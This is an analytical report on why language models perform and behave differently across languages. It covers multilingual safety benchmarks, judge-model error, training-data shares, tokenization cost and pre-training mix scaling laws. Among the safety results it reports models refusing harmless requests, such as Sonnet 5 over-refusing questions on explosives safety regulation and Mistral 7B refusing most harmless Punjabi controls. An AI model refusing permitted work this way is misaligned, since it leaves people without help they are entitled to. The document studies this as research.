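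Sonnet 4.5 is a clearer exception because it did best in English on both measures. Across the five models and six other languages, over-refusal was higher than in English in 29 of 30 comparisons. The safe response rate was also higher in 16 of those 29, and lower in the other 13. When a model does worse on both kinds of request, it may be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in that language, or the translations may have made them harder to tell apart. Greater caution alone would not explain the result.

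The 0.77-point safety gap between English and Arabic in Opus 4.6 is probably not due to chance, although Anthropic did not report margins of error for each language. The margin for all seven languages together is ±0.05 points. If that is a 95% interval for independent responses, the test had roughly 57,000 responses to harmful requests, or about 8,000 per language, and the gap would be well outside the margin of error for samples of that size. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the rates combine results with and without extended reasoning, and one badly worded request could cause failures in both.

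Translation is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the Arabic versions sounded more threatening than the English ones, the model would refuse more requests of both kinds even if it were no more cautious in Arabic. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to compare the responses to each request in both languages and have bilingual reviewers check the wording.

The high scores also leave few failures to break down by type of harm. At 8,000 responses per language, Opus 4.6 would have failed about 70 times in English and 10 times in Arabic. Across 15 topics, that averages about five failures per topic in English and fewer than one in Arabic, so the gap between languages on a single topic would have an even wider margin of error than the gaps in small school subjects.

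Anthropic also tested harder harmless questions, with elaborate justifications and academic framing, but only in English. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of them, compared with 0.04% of the ordinary harmless requests in English. Its tiny over-refusal gaps in the table may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles requests that take more judgment.

### Newer results by topic

Anthropic's cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, from June to September 2026, cover 16 topics in the same seven languages but give each rate only for all the languages combined. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, tested without the claude.ai instructions, responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Anthropic says it graded responses strictly to find more kinds of failure.

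Scores from different cards are not directly comparable because Anthropic updates the test. Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.38% for safe responses in February and 97.71% in June, a drop larger than any of its differences between languages. Comparing a model's English score from one card with its Arabic score from another could therefore produce a false gap.

The newer cards do separate some types of harm. For Claude Opus 5 without the claude.ai instructions, Anthropic reports these results:

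| Topic | Safe responses to risky requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 100% | 0.15% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 0.09% |
| Disordered eating | 96.89% | 0.01% |

Most of the difference in score between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which scored 96.34% overall, came from requests about illegal substances. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give practical detail while trying to reduce the harm. Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6, mainly in the explosives category, where it was sometimes too cautious about questions on safety procedures and regulation.

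An earlier model also varied more by topic than by language. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed more than 25% of the time on illegal and controlled substances, a new topic in the test. Differences between the seven languages were minimal. But languages could still differ widely on a single topic, which averages over all topics or all languages would not show.

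### IndicSafe

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Nepali. They wrote 500 prompts in English, drawing on news reports and harmful online posts about subjects such as caste and religion. Native speakers translated them into the 12 languages, making 6,000 in total. Of the 500, 125 are harmless controls, and the other eight categories have 45 to 51 prompts each.

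GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. The next table shows the results for four of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |
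| All ten | 50.5% | 18.7% | 18.4% | 12.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o Mini gave almost the same share of safe responses, but GPT-4o Mini gave about eight times as many unsafe ones. The published rates cover only the 12 South Asian languages, so a reader can't use them to calculate either gap with English.

The paper's best-known figure is that all 12 versions of a prompt got the same label from a given model only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri say this means the judgment changes in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes. That overstates the effect of switching languages, because one different label among the 12 counts as disagreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 labels would match for only about 12% of prompts. A looser measure of each model's consistency ranges from 58.0% for Mistral 7B to 84.8% for Grok-3.

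Another measure, the language consistency index, is the average entropy of the labels. If *p* is the share of a prompt's 12 versions that got a particular label, then:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the four labels. Entropy is 0, the best score, if all versions got the same label, even if that label is unsafe. It is 2 if the versions are spread evenly over the four labels. Eleven safe responses and one refusal give 0.41, and ten and two give 0.65. Grok-3 averaged 0.51 and Mistral 7B averaged 1.35. The index doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is, so six safe responses and six refusals give 1, as do six safe and six unsafe responses.

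The labels also lower the measured consistency. The instructions for GPT-4o put an appropriate refusal under "safe" but also had a separate label for refusals, so two equally good refusals could count as a disagreement. For example, one Kannada response that discouraged arson counted as safe, while another that declined to teach shoplifting counted as a refusal.

To compare types of harm, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri calculated a category bias score, which measures whether a model's responses in a category are disproportionately unsafe or refusals. More than 60% of responses to political and religious prompts were either unsafe or refusals. This combined figure doesn't show which problem is larger. The researchers interpret it as caution, but unsafe answers are the opposite of cautious. Refusals were most common for political manipulation, harmful instructions and religious provocation. Health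 and caste prompts got somewhat more balanced responses.

Models refused 4% to 9% of the harmless controls, but the rate was much higher for some combinations of model and language. Mistral 7B refused 77 of the 125 controls in Punjabi (61.6%). Qwen1.5 refused most often in Hindi (33.6%), although Hindi is among the better-resourced of the 12 languages. So not every model refuses more often in languages with less text.

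Some of the apparent safety failures probably occur because the model can't write the language well. GPT-4o was instructed to count factually incorrect answers as unsafe, even if they were harmless. Qwen1.5 gave about 273 safe responses out of 6,000 (4.6%). Even if all of these were answers to the 1,500 harmless controls, the model would have answered only 18% of the controls safely. Such a low rate on simple factual and practical questions suggests that the model struggles with these languages in general.

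The researchers also cut off every response at 200 tokens. Many models need more tokens for the same sentence in an Indian script, so they would have had less room to finish an answer. GPT-4o labeled one Kannada response ambiguous because it was incomplete. Ambiguous labels were especially common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, and some of them may be due to this limit. The researchers checked that two common tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) could represent the prompts in all 12 languages, but that doesn't show whether the tested models could finish their answers within 200 tokens.

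### M-ALERT and the English propaganda score

*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, an older test that shows how much a total score can depend on one category. It has about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages (English, French, German, Italian and Spanish). Software translated the prompts, each of which belongs to one of 32 categories of harm. Another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each response was safe. M-ALERT measures only the safety gap, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks.

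Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave safe responses to 55.1% of the propaganda prompts in English and 96.5% in German, a safety gap of −41.5 points. Its overall score was also lower in English, at 97.2% against 99.0%. If all 32 categories are weighted equally, which is consistent with the overall scores, propaganda accounts for about 1.3 points of the 1.8-point difference in overall score.

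On propaganda prompts, five of the ten models that the researchers studied in depth were safer in German and five were safer in English. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 74.4% in English and 62.3% in German. Gaps in other categories also varied by model. Llama 3 responded safely to every English prompt about tax crime but to only 67.7% of the Italian ones.

Friedrich and colleagues attribute the differences between languages more to inconsistent safety behavior in the models than to translation. They suggest that safety data is lacking for some languages, which would be a problem with the fine-tuning mix. They checked one propaganda prompt by hand. Given the English prompt for "a fake news article about Donald Trump", Llama 3.1 wrote a mock report in which Trump declared himself the greatest burger connoisseur of all time. It refused the German version. The researchers considered the translation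 accurate, but the German uses *gefälschten Artikel*, which can mean a forged article, and omits the word "news", so it could sound more like a request to deceive. The English response also seems closer to satire than to propaganda, so it is debatable whether refusing was better.

### Who decides what is safe

People can't label tens of thousands of responses cheaply, so most of these results depend on a judge model. If the judge is less accurate in one language, it can create a gap or hide one. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe responses, *c* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels unsafe. Then:

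measured unsafe rate = *u* × *c* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are unsafe in both English and Odia, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in each language. If the judge catches 90% of the unsafe responses in English but only 70% in Odia, the measured rates are 10.8% and 8.8%. The model looks 2 points safer in Odia only because the judge misses more unsafe responses in that language.

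When almost every response is safe, the grading errors that affect the score most are safe responses wrongly flagged as unsafe. The difference of 0.77 percentage points between English and Arabic for Opus 4.6 could come entirely from a grader that wrongly flagged about eight more responses per 1,000 in English than in Arabic.

To check GPT-4o's labels, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had 18 bilingual annotators review 3,000 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

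κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators averaged 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Given the overall mix of labels, that means they chose the same label about 76% of the time. The annotators' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.67, so many of the disagreements may be over borderline responses.

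Agreement, measured by kappa, was highest in Hindi, at 0.69, and lowest in Nepali, at 0.57. But with about 250 responses per language, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-4o judges Nepali responses less accurately. By category, kappa ranged from 0.71 for harmful instructions to 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. In a separate check of 400 responses, GPT-4o had labeled 33 unsafe responses as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, so its labels probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are.

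The choice of judge can also determine whether a category counts as harmful. M-ALERT is based on ALERT, an English test whose judge had no separate rule against propaganda. Friedrich and colleagues found the low propaganda scores only after switching to Llama Guard 3.

Even a perfect judge would need a rule for what counts as harm, and laws and customs differ between countries. Some allow cannabis, for example, and others ban it. Giving each language its own rule wouldn't solve this, because Spanish and English are each used in many countries with different laws. The models' overall safety scores rose by around 2% when Friedrich and colleagues left out cannabis and propaganda, and fell by more than 2% when they left out hate speech, where most models do well.

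## Training-data imbalance: how much text a language has

Most explanations of the gap start with training data, because English has far more text than almost any other language. But an imbalance in the data can mean four things.

A language's share is the percentage of training tokens in that language, and its amount is the number of those tokens. Suppose one developer trains a model on 1 trillion tokens, 1% of them Swahili, and another uses 20 trillion tokens, 0.1% of them Swahili. Swahili's share is one-tenth as large in the second dataset, but its amount is twice as large, at 20 billion tokens instead of 10 billion.

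Quality is how well the text represents the way people use the language. A page count doesn't measure this. The Cebuano Wikipedia, for example, has many pages, but they are mostly machine-written. Subject coverage is the amount of text about a particular field. A language could have a lot of news and religious writing but almost nothing on tax law or pharmacology.

Collecting more Swahili news would increase both the amount of Swahili in the training data and its share of the total. But it would do little to close the gap on pharmacology questions unless the model could also use what it had learned about drugs from English text.

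### What developers publish

Estimates of how much of the web is in each language differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at only 20.1% of web pages, with Chinese at 19.0% and Hindi at 3.8%. W3Techs counts sites and OBDILCI counts pages, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the World Bank's figure of nearly half for English is for URLs, the addresses of individual pages. The estimates also depend on which sites are included. OBDILCI's figure for Chinese falls to 2.8% among the most visited sites.

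Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is closer to what developers use. In its August 2026 edition, 122 languages each account for less than 0.1% of pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1% of Common Crawl*. Together, the 122 languages make up less than 12.2%. The title's figure of 1.7 billion speakers is uncertain because Keenable has speaker estimates for only seven of the languages. The percentages are shares of pages rather than tokens, so a one-line page counts as much as a long article.

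Figures for the languages in a model's training data are rarer, and those for PaLM date from 2022. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though models already on the market have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the law is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and data protection. It is less useful for research on languages. Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act*, a dataset built from the summaries, lists what each one discloses: a size band for each type of data, the date when collection ended, and yes-or-no answers about the kinds of source, none of which gives a language's share.

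A blog post by Kieran Maynard also reports that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not filed a summary on the official template. These companies describe their data in general terms, such as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information, licensed data". Anthropic's notice on training lists web pages collected by its crawler and datasets from other organisations among its sources. For most leading models, outside researchers therefore have to estimate the amount of training text in a language from a proxy, such as its number of Wikipedia pages.

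### From less text to lower scores

The usual argument is that a language with less text on the web also has less in the training set, so a model learns less of the language and fewer of the facts recorded only in it. On this account, what the model learns from other languages does not make up for the gap, so it scores lower on tests in that language.

A language's share of the web is a plausible guide to its share of a training set, but this is hard to check. The two shares may be quite different because developers filter pages, license other material and can repeat scarce text. Even so, these choices are unlikely to give Yoruba more text than English.

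Few dispute that more text helps. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, call the role of data quantity in pre-training uncontroversial. How much it helps is less clear, because a model that has learned arithmetic in English only needs enough Swahili to understand the question to solve a Swahili word problem. If a modest amount of text is enough for that, the gap could be small even if English had a thousand times as much text as Swahili. Claude Fable 5.2's small loss in Yoruba on Global-MMLU is consistent with this explanation.

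The last step assumes that the test is equally hard in both languages, which translation errors can undermine.

The correlational evidence mostly supports the argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average gap on Global-MMLU was much larger in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Da Silva and Eicher found a rank correlation of −0.594 between a language's resource class and its gap (−1 would mean the gap always shrank as the class rose).

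Correlations like these can't show which kind of imbalance is responsible, because languages with a large share of the text usually also have more tokens, better text and wider subject coverage. Many of these languages are also European, use the Latin alphabet and are related to English, and commercial software translates several of them unusually well. A researcher who compared only German and Amharic could attribute the whole difference in scores to any of these factors.

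### Languages that don't fit

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, found that models often don't score highest in English, so the amount of text a language has can't be the only factor. They tested three models on 40 short scenarios, each followed by a yes-or-no question. One scenario reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native-speaker linguists adapted the English items into 11 other languages. Each model answered every question in one word, 120 times per language, and 40 native speakers of each language took the same test.

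The table gives the estimated accuracy for eight of the languages:

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| German | 94% | 87% | 82% | 88% |
| Turkish | 96% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

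English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has far less text.

The questions seem about equally hard for people in English and Spanish, so a faulty adaptation doesn't obviously explain the difference in scores. But the test has only 40 items, worth 2.5 points each, so GPT-4o's 12-point advantage in Spanish amounts to about five items. Asking each question 120 times gives a precise score on these items but little information about how the model would do on others. The items also share one sentence pattern, and a one-word answer leaves no room for written reasoning. The study is good evidence that English isn't always the best language on a narrow task, but much weaker evidence that these models understand Spanish better in general.

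The amount of available text is a harder explanation to apply to Japanese. Joshi and colleagues put Japanese in class 5, together with English and Spanish, yet all three models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that its script and limited data both contribute, but limited data is a doubtful explanation for a class 5 language.

The study measured language size by number of speakers, not amount of text, so its finding that size matters more for languages with non-Latin scripts is about speakers. That finding also rests on only five such languages. The study reports very small p-values because it analysed more than 50,000 answers per model, but those answers come from only 12 languages, and a claim about what makes a language easy depends on the number of languages. The same problem affects its finding that models do better in languages whose vocabulary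 is close to that of Spanish. The study also chose Spanish as the reference point because models had scored so well in it, and Italian and Catalan, two of its close relatives, also happened to score well.

Some languages do better than their resource class predicts. In da Silva and Eicher's experiment, the gap was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese. Swahili and Yoruba are both in class 2, but Claude Haiku 5.5 loses about twice as much of its English score in Yoruba as in Swahili. The classes date from 2020, so Swahili may have much more text in current training sets than its class suggests, but this can't be confirmed without figures from the developers.

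### Why a gap in one subject doesn't reveal missing text

It is tempting to use category gaps to find out what a training set lacks. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, which has professional translations of five MMLU subjects into 16 African languages. The models scored an average of 30 points lower in these languages than in English. The results for GPT-4o and for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, were:

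| Subject | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African average | GPT-4o gap in points | o1 gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 95.0% | 79.6% | 15.4 | 10.8 |
| Global facts | 68.0% | 47.6% | 20.4 | 7.8 |
| International law | 91.0% | 67.4% | 23.6 | 15.3 |
| Geography | 92.0% | 58.1% | 33.9 | 19.2 |
| Microeconomics | 97.0% | 58.4% | 38.6 | 21.6 |

Microeconomics has the largest gap for both models. One might conclude that the training sets contain very little economics in African languages. That could well be true, but the table doesn't show it. In simplified form:

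category gap = loss from missing text on the subject + loss from weaker general command of the language + loss from translation and marking

GPT-4o's 38.6 points could be 30 + 5 + 3.6 or 5 + 20 + 13.6, but the test measures only the sum. The other two terms probably vary by subject. Economics questions depend on expressions such as "marginal cost", which may have no settled translation in a language, so a translator may have to choose a phrase that never appeared in the model's training data. Arithmetic questions consist partly of numerals, which can stay the same in translation.

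Subjects also differ in how far the English score can fall before it reaches chance. GPT-4o's English score on global facts was 43 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the gap was 20.4 points, or 47% of that margin. In microeconomics, its English score was 72 points above chance and the gap was 38.6 points, or 54% of the margin. The two gaps are much closer as percentages of the margin than in points.

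A count of training documents by subject and language would help, but developers rarely publish one. Even with one, comparisons between languages would be hard to interpret, because a language with little text on economics probably has little text on most subjects. It may also have a different script, belong to a different family and have worse test translations. Adding economics text in one language and changing nothing else would be a more direct test.

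### Why some languages take more tokens

The amount of text in a language also affects how a tokenizer splits that text. A tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, such as about 128,000 entries in one set of experiments in *TokEval* (Meister, 2026). Byte-pair encoding favours frequent sequences, so languages with more text tend to get more entries, leaving fewer for other languages.

If the sample is 95% English and 0.1% Amharic, a word that appears once in every 1,000 Amharic words appears about once per million words of the sample. An English word that appears only once in every 950,000 English words is just as frequent in the sample. The common Amharic word is therefore no more likely than a very rare English one to get its own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and the tokenizer will probably split the Amharic word into pieces.

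The writing system adds to the difference. Most tokenizers now start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than whole characters. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and an Amharic character takes three, so a single Amharic character can become several tokens. CLEAR (2026) illustrates the combined effect with a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic.

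An English-heavy training sample is only one reason tokenizers need more tokens for some languages than for others. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 tokenizers, each built for only one of 97 languages. Even when the tokenizers had the same vocabulary size and amount of comparable text, the number of tokens needed for the same content varied widely between languages.

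Researchers often measure splitting in tokens per word, called fertility. *The African Language Tax (2026)* cites a study of 25 European languages in which English had about 1.2 tokens per word, and Greek and Maltese about 3.1. This measure depends on what counts as a word. *IndicGenBench (2024)* reports 4.1 tokens per word for Pashto and 19.9 for Tibetan, but Tibetan has no spaces between words, which may account for much of the difference. Comparing translations of the same sentence, as in the CLEAR example, avoids this problem.

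A service that charges by the token charges six times as much for the Amharic sentence as for the English one, and a model that writes one token at a time needs about six times as long to produce it. The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, also holds less Amharic text. A 120,000-token window fits about 9,200 English sentences of this length but only about 1,500 Amharic ones.

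Training on twice as many tokens usually costs about twice as much, because developers tend to cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, and twice as many tokens fill twice as many sequences. Lundin and colleagues estimate that it would cost four times as much. They reason that a model compares every token in a sequence with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence's length. Their estimate would apply if the sequences themselves doubled in length.

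### Whether splitting lowers accuracy

The effect of higher token counts on accuracy is disputed. They can fairly clearly reduce it indirectly, because fewer worked examples fit into the prompt, as happened with GPT-3 in Telugu. *IndicGenBench* found that this limit was much tighter for Odia and Punjabi than for Hindi. Current models have far larger context windows, so the limit should rarely matter for a short question.

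Splitting words into pieces might also make a language harder to learn, because the model has to combine several pieces, often meaningless on their own, before it can use a word. Lundin and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing tokens per word with accuracy across languages, for each pairing of ten models and five subjects. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 comparisons, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with accuracy 8 to 18.5 points lower.

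The comparisons all use the same languages, so they are far from 50 independent results. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of splitting from that of the amount of training data. A language with little text gets few vocabulary entries and gives the model less to learn from. Either could lower the score. Da Silva and Eicher's result for tokenization was inconclusive.

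To avoid this problem, Meister trained small models, with 1.27 billion parameters, that differed only in their tokenizers. She measured how well they predicted text in bits per byte, the average of −log₂ *p* per byte of text, where lower is better. Unlike a score per token, this doesn't depend on how the tokenizer divides the text. Across 29 tokenizers, average splitting had little relation to prediction in the 31 languages of the training data (rank correlation 0.22, not significant). Over all 215 languages in the test collection, more splitting went with better prediction (−0.57), but that result was no longer significant when Meister measured splitting on a different set of texts. Within a single language, however, more splitting went with worse prediction.

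Making token counts more equal across languages did not solve the problem either. The tokenizer with the most even counts led to some of the worst predictions among comparable tokenizers. Meister suggests, but has not tested, that this tokenizer reserves many vocabulary entries for languages that seldom appear in training, so the model has little data for learning those entries.

These models did no better than chance on a multilingual reading test, so the experiment can't show how much splitting lowers scores. The earlier experiments that Meister reviews had conflicting results. In a 2021 experiment, replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one built for a single language improved results on nearly all tasks, and the effect was about as large as that of the language's share of the training data. In a 2024 experiment, tokens per word did not reliably predict performance.

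Part of the disagreement is about how to count text. Arnett and Bergen compared fusional languages, such as English and Spanish, with agglutinative ones, such as Turkish and Finnish, which build long words from many parts. They first used 1,989 small models, each trained on one language, with equal numbers of tokens across languages. The models for agglutinative languages predicted text worse. The number of tokens needed to express the same content in each language did not explain this, since it did not correlate significantly with how well the models predicted text.

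Arnett and Bergen then examined models whose developers had corrected for the byte premium, the number of bytes a language needs to express the same content, relative to English. A language with a premium of 3 got 30 megabytes of text for every 10 megabytes of English. With this correction, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). They conclude that agglutinative languages are not inherently harder for models, and that earlier studies had unintentionally trained models on less content in those languages. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models (2026)*, a review, similarly reports that the difference becomes much smaller when researchers adjust for sequence length and for how the vocabulary is divided between languages.

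Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) dispute the conclusion in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. The two sets of models also differed in their vocabulary size, their tokenizers and the languages they covered, so any of these could have reduced the difference. A *p*-value of 0.077 is also weak evidence that no difference remains. They propose that another reason agglutinative languages might be harder to predict is that more tokens can plausibly come next. In a collection of European Parliament speeches, a token within a word had on average 2.1 different neighbours in English and 7.1 in Finnish. But they did not test whether this number predicts how well models do.

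They suggest isolating the effect of the byte premium by training two models on the same language, with the same tokenizer and design, and comparing their scores on the same test. One model would be trained on 10 megabytes of text and the other on 10 megabytes multiplied by the language's premium.

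## The language mix in pre-training

A developer's budget covers a limited number of training tokens, so using more Swahili means using less English. The share of tokens from each language is called the pre-training mix. The amount of text that exists in each language limits the mix but doesn't fully determine it, because the developer can leave out some of the English text and repeat the Swahili text several times.

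The traditional rule for setting the shares has one adjustable number, *a*. If language *i* has *n*ᵢ tokens of text, its share of the training is:

*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ^*a* / Σⱼ *n*ⱼ^*a*

The sum runs over all the languages. When *a* = 1, each language's share of training equals its share of the available text, and when *a* = 0, all languages get equal shares. Many papers report the "temperature" instead, which is 1/*a*.

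For example, a developer with 900 billion tokens of English, 1 billion tokens of Swahili and a training budget of 901 billion tokens could use every token exactly once.

| *a* | Swahili share of training | Passes over the Swahili text | English text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.85% | 8 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 29 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 104 | 89% |
| 0 | 50% | 450 | 50% |

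At *a* = 0.3, Swahili gets about a hundred times the share it has at *a* = 1, and the model still trains on most of the English text. But Swahili's 11.5% of the budget is 104 billion tokens, so the model trains on the same billion tokens of Swahili about 104 times. Whether this repetition is sensible depends on how much the model still learns from the later passes.

### What repeated text is worth

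Researchers usually judge a mix by the loss of a model trained on it. The loss is the average of −log *p* on text kept out of training, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the training text is repeated too many times, the model overfits, which means it starts to memorise that text and its loss on the held-out text rises.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that when a model trains on a single collection of text, about four passes are nearly as good as new text. Further passes bring meaningful gains up to about 16, and the gains end at about 40. By that measure, more than half of the 104 passes would be useless.

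In a mix, however, only the Swahili text repeats, while the English text is always new. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on such mixes, with 101 million to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was either in German, French or Swahili, or from a field such as mathematics. For the languages, the best number of passes over the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20. It rose with the training budget and fell with model size, since larger models memorise more easily.

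In the example, 15 to 20 passes would give Swahili 1.7% to 2.2% of the budget, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.6. This is only a rough guide, because the Swahili experiments used at most 500 million tokens of Swahili and about 54 billion tokens in total. A developer would use a larger budget and a larger model, and either could change the best number of passes.

### Transfer and competition in one model

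Training a model on text in one language can improve its performance in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. Spanish text can help with Portuguese because the two languages share many words, and a model can learn arithmetic from English text and then use it in Swahili.

According to *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026), adding languages can also exhaust a model's capacity, because languages share many parameters but each needs some of its own. Researchers call the resulting damage the curse of multilinguality. It is worst in small models, where low-resource languages may not benefit from transfer at all.

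Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both effects. Their study has 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, text from more than 400 languages and evaluation in 48. To study competition, they trained models on 4 to 50 languages in equal shares and compared them with models trained on one or two. They then fitted this formula to the loss in a target language:

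loss = L₀ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens in the target language. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. The remaining letters are constants estimated from the runs. As languages are added, the size term grows because φ is positive (0.11), which is competition, and the text term shrinks because ψ is negative (−0.04), which is transfer.

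Going from 1 to 50 languages, with the same number of tokens in the target language, multiplies the size term by 1.54 and the text term by 0.86. The net effect depends on how much each term contributes to the loss above L₀. In a small model with plenty of text, the size term might contribute 60%, and the loss above L₀ would rise by about 26%. In a large model with little text per language, the size term might contribute only 10%, and the loss above L₀ would fall by about 8%.

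The formula also gives a rule for growing a model. To multiply the number of languages by *r* without raising the loss in any of them, at the lowest computing cost, a developer should multiply:

- the number of parameters by *r*^(φ/α)
- the total number of training tokens by *r*^(1 + ψ/β)

Under this rule, training on four times as many languages takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens, so each language needs 32% less text. The computing required is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises 3.8-fold, nearly as much as the number of languages. Combining languages in one model therefore saves a lot of text but very little computing. The saving in text matters most for languages with no more text available, but the rule describes those languages least well because it assumes equal shares and ignores repetition.

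### The ATLAS scaling law

For mixes with unequal shares, Longpre and colleagues use a more detailed formula, the adaptive transfer scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and N is again the number of parameters. But D is now a count of effective tokens, which includes text in other languages to the extent that it helps:

D = S(target) + τ₁ S(language 1) + τ₂ S(language 2) + τ₃ S(language 3) + τ₀ S(all others)

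Each τ is a weight estimated from the training runs. A weight of 0.2 for Spanish would mean that five Spanish tokens count as much as one token in the target language. The three languages that appear most often with the target language in the training mixes have their own weights.

The function S discounts repeated text. If a run uses T tokens from a language that has only U different ones, then:

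S = T, if T is no larger than U

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(T/U − 1))) / λ], if T is larger than U

The constant λ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and S cannot exceed U × (1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.1, the 104 passes over the Swahili text would count as 11 billion tokens, with the first 20 passes accounting for 9.5 billion of them.

The researchers tested the law by predicting the loss of runs they had not used to estimate its constants. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average loss, and negative for worse ones.

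| What the law counts | Random runs | Largest models | New mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target language only (the standard Chinchilla law) | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| Share of the target's language family | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, with all other languages pooled | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, with three languages weighted separately | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Separate weights make a difference only for new mixes, where it matters which other languages the model trained on.

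A law that fits the loss well doesn't necessarily lead to a good mix. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used several laws to choose shares for ten languages and trained a 243-million-parameter model on each mix. The model trained on the mix chosen with ATLAS had a higher total loss (25.35) than the one trained on equal shares (24.44). The lowest loss (24.11) came from the mix chosen with the paper's own method, which also estimates how much each language helps each of the others.

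### Which languages help which

Longpre and colleagues also built a table of transfer between 38 languages, with 38 × 38 = 1,444 entries. Each entry compares two models of 2 billion parameters. One trains on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. The other trains on equal amounts of the target language and a second language until it reaches the same loss in the target. If it needs T billion tokens in total, then:

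transfer score = (84 − T) / 42

A score of 0 means that T is 84. The model needed the same 42 billion tokens of the target language, so the second language made no difference. The score is 0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens in total, and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main chart, followed by French (16), Spanish (13) and Hebrew (11). Closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian or Indonesian and Malay, also helped each other. Pairs with the same script averaged a score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. So the second language usually slowed learning in the target language, but less when the two shared a script.

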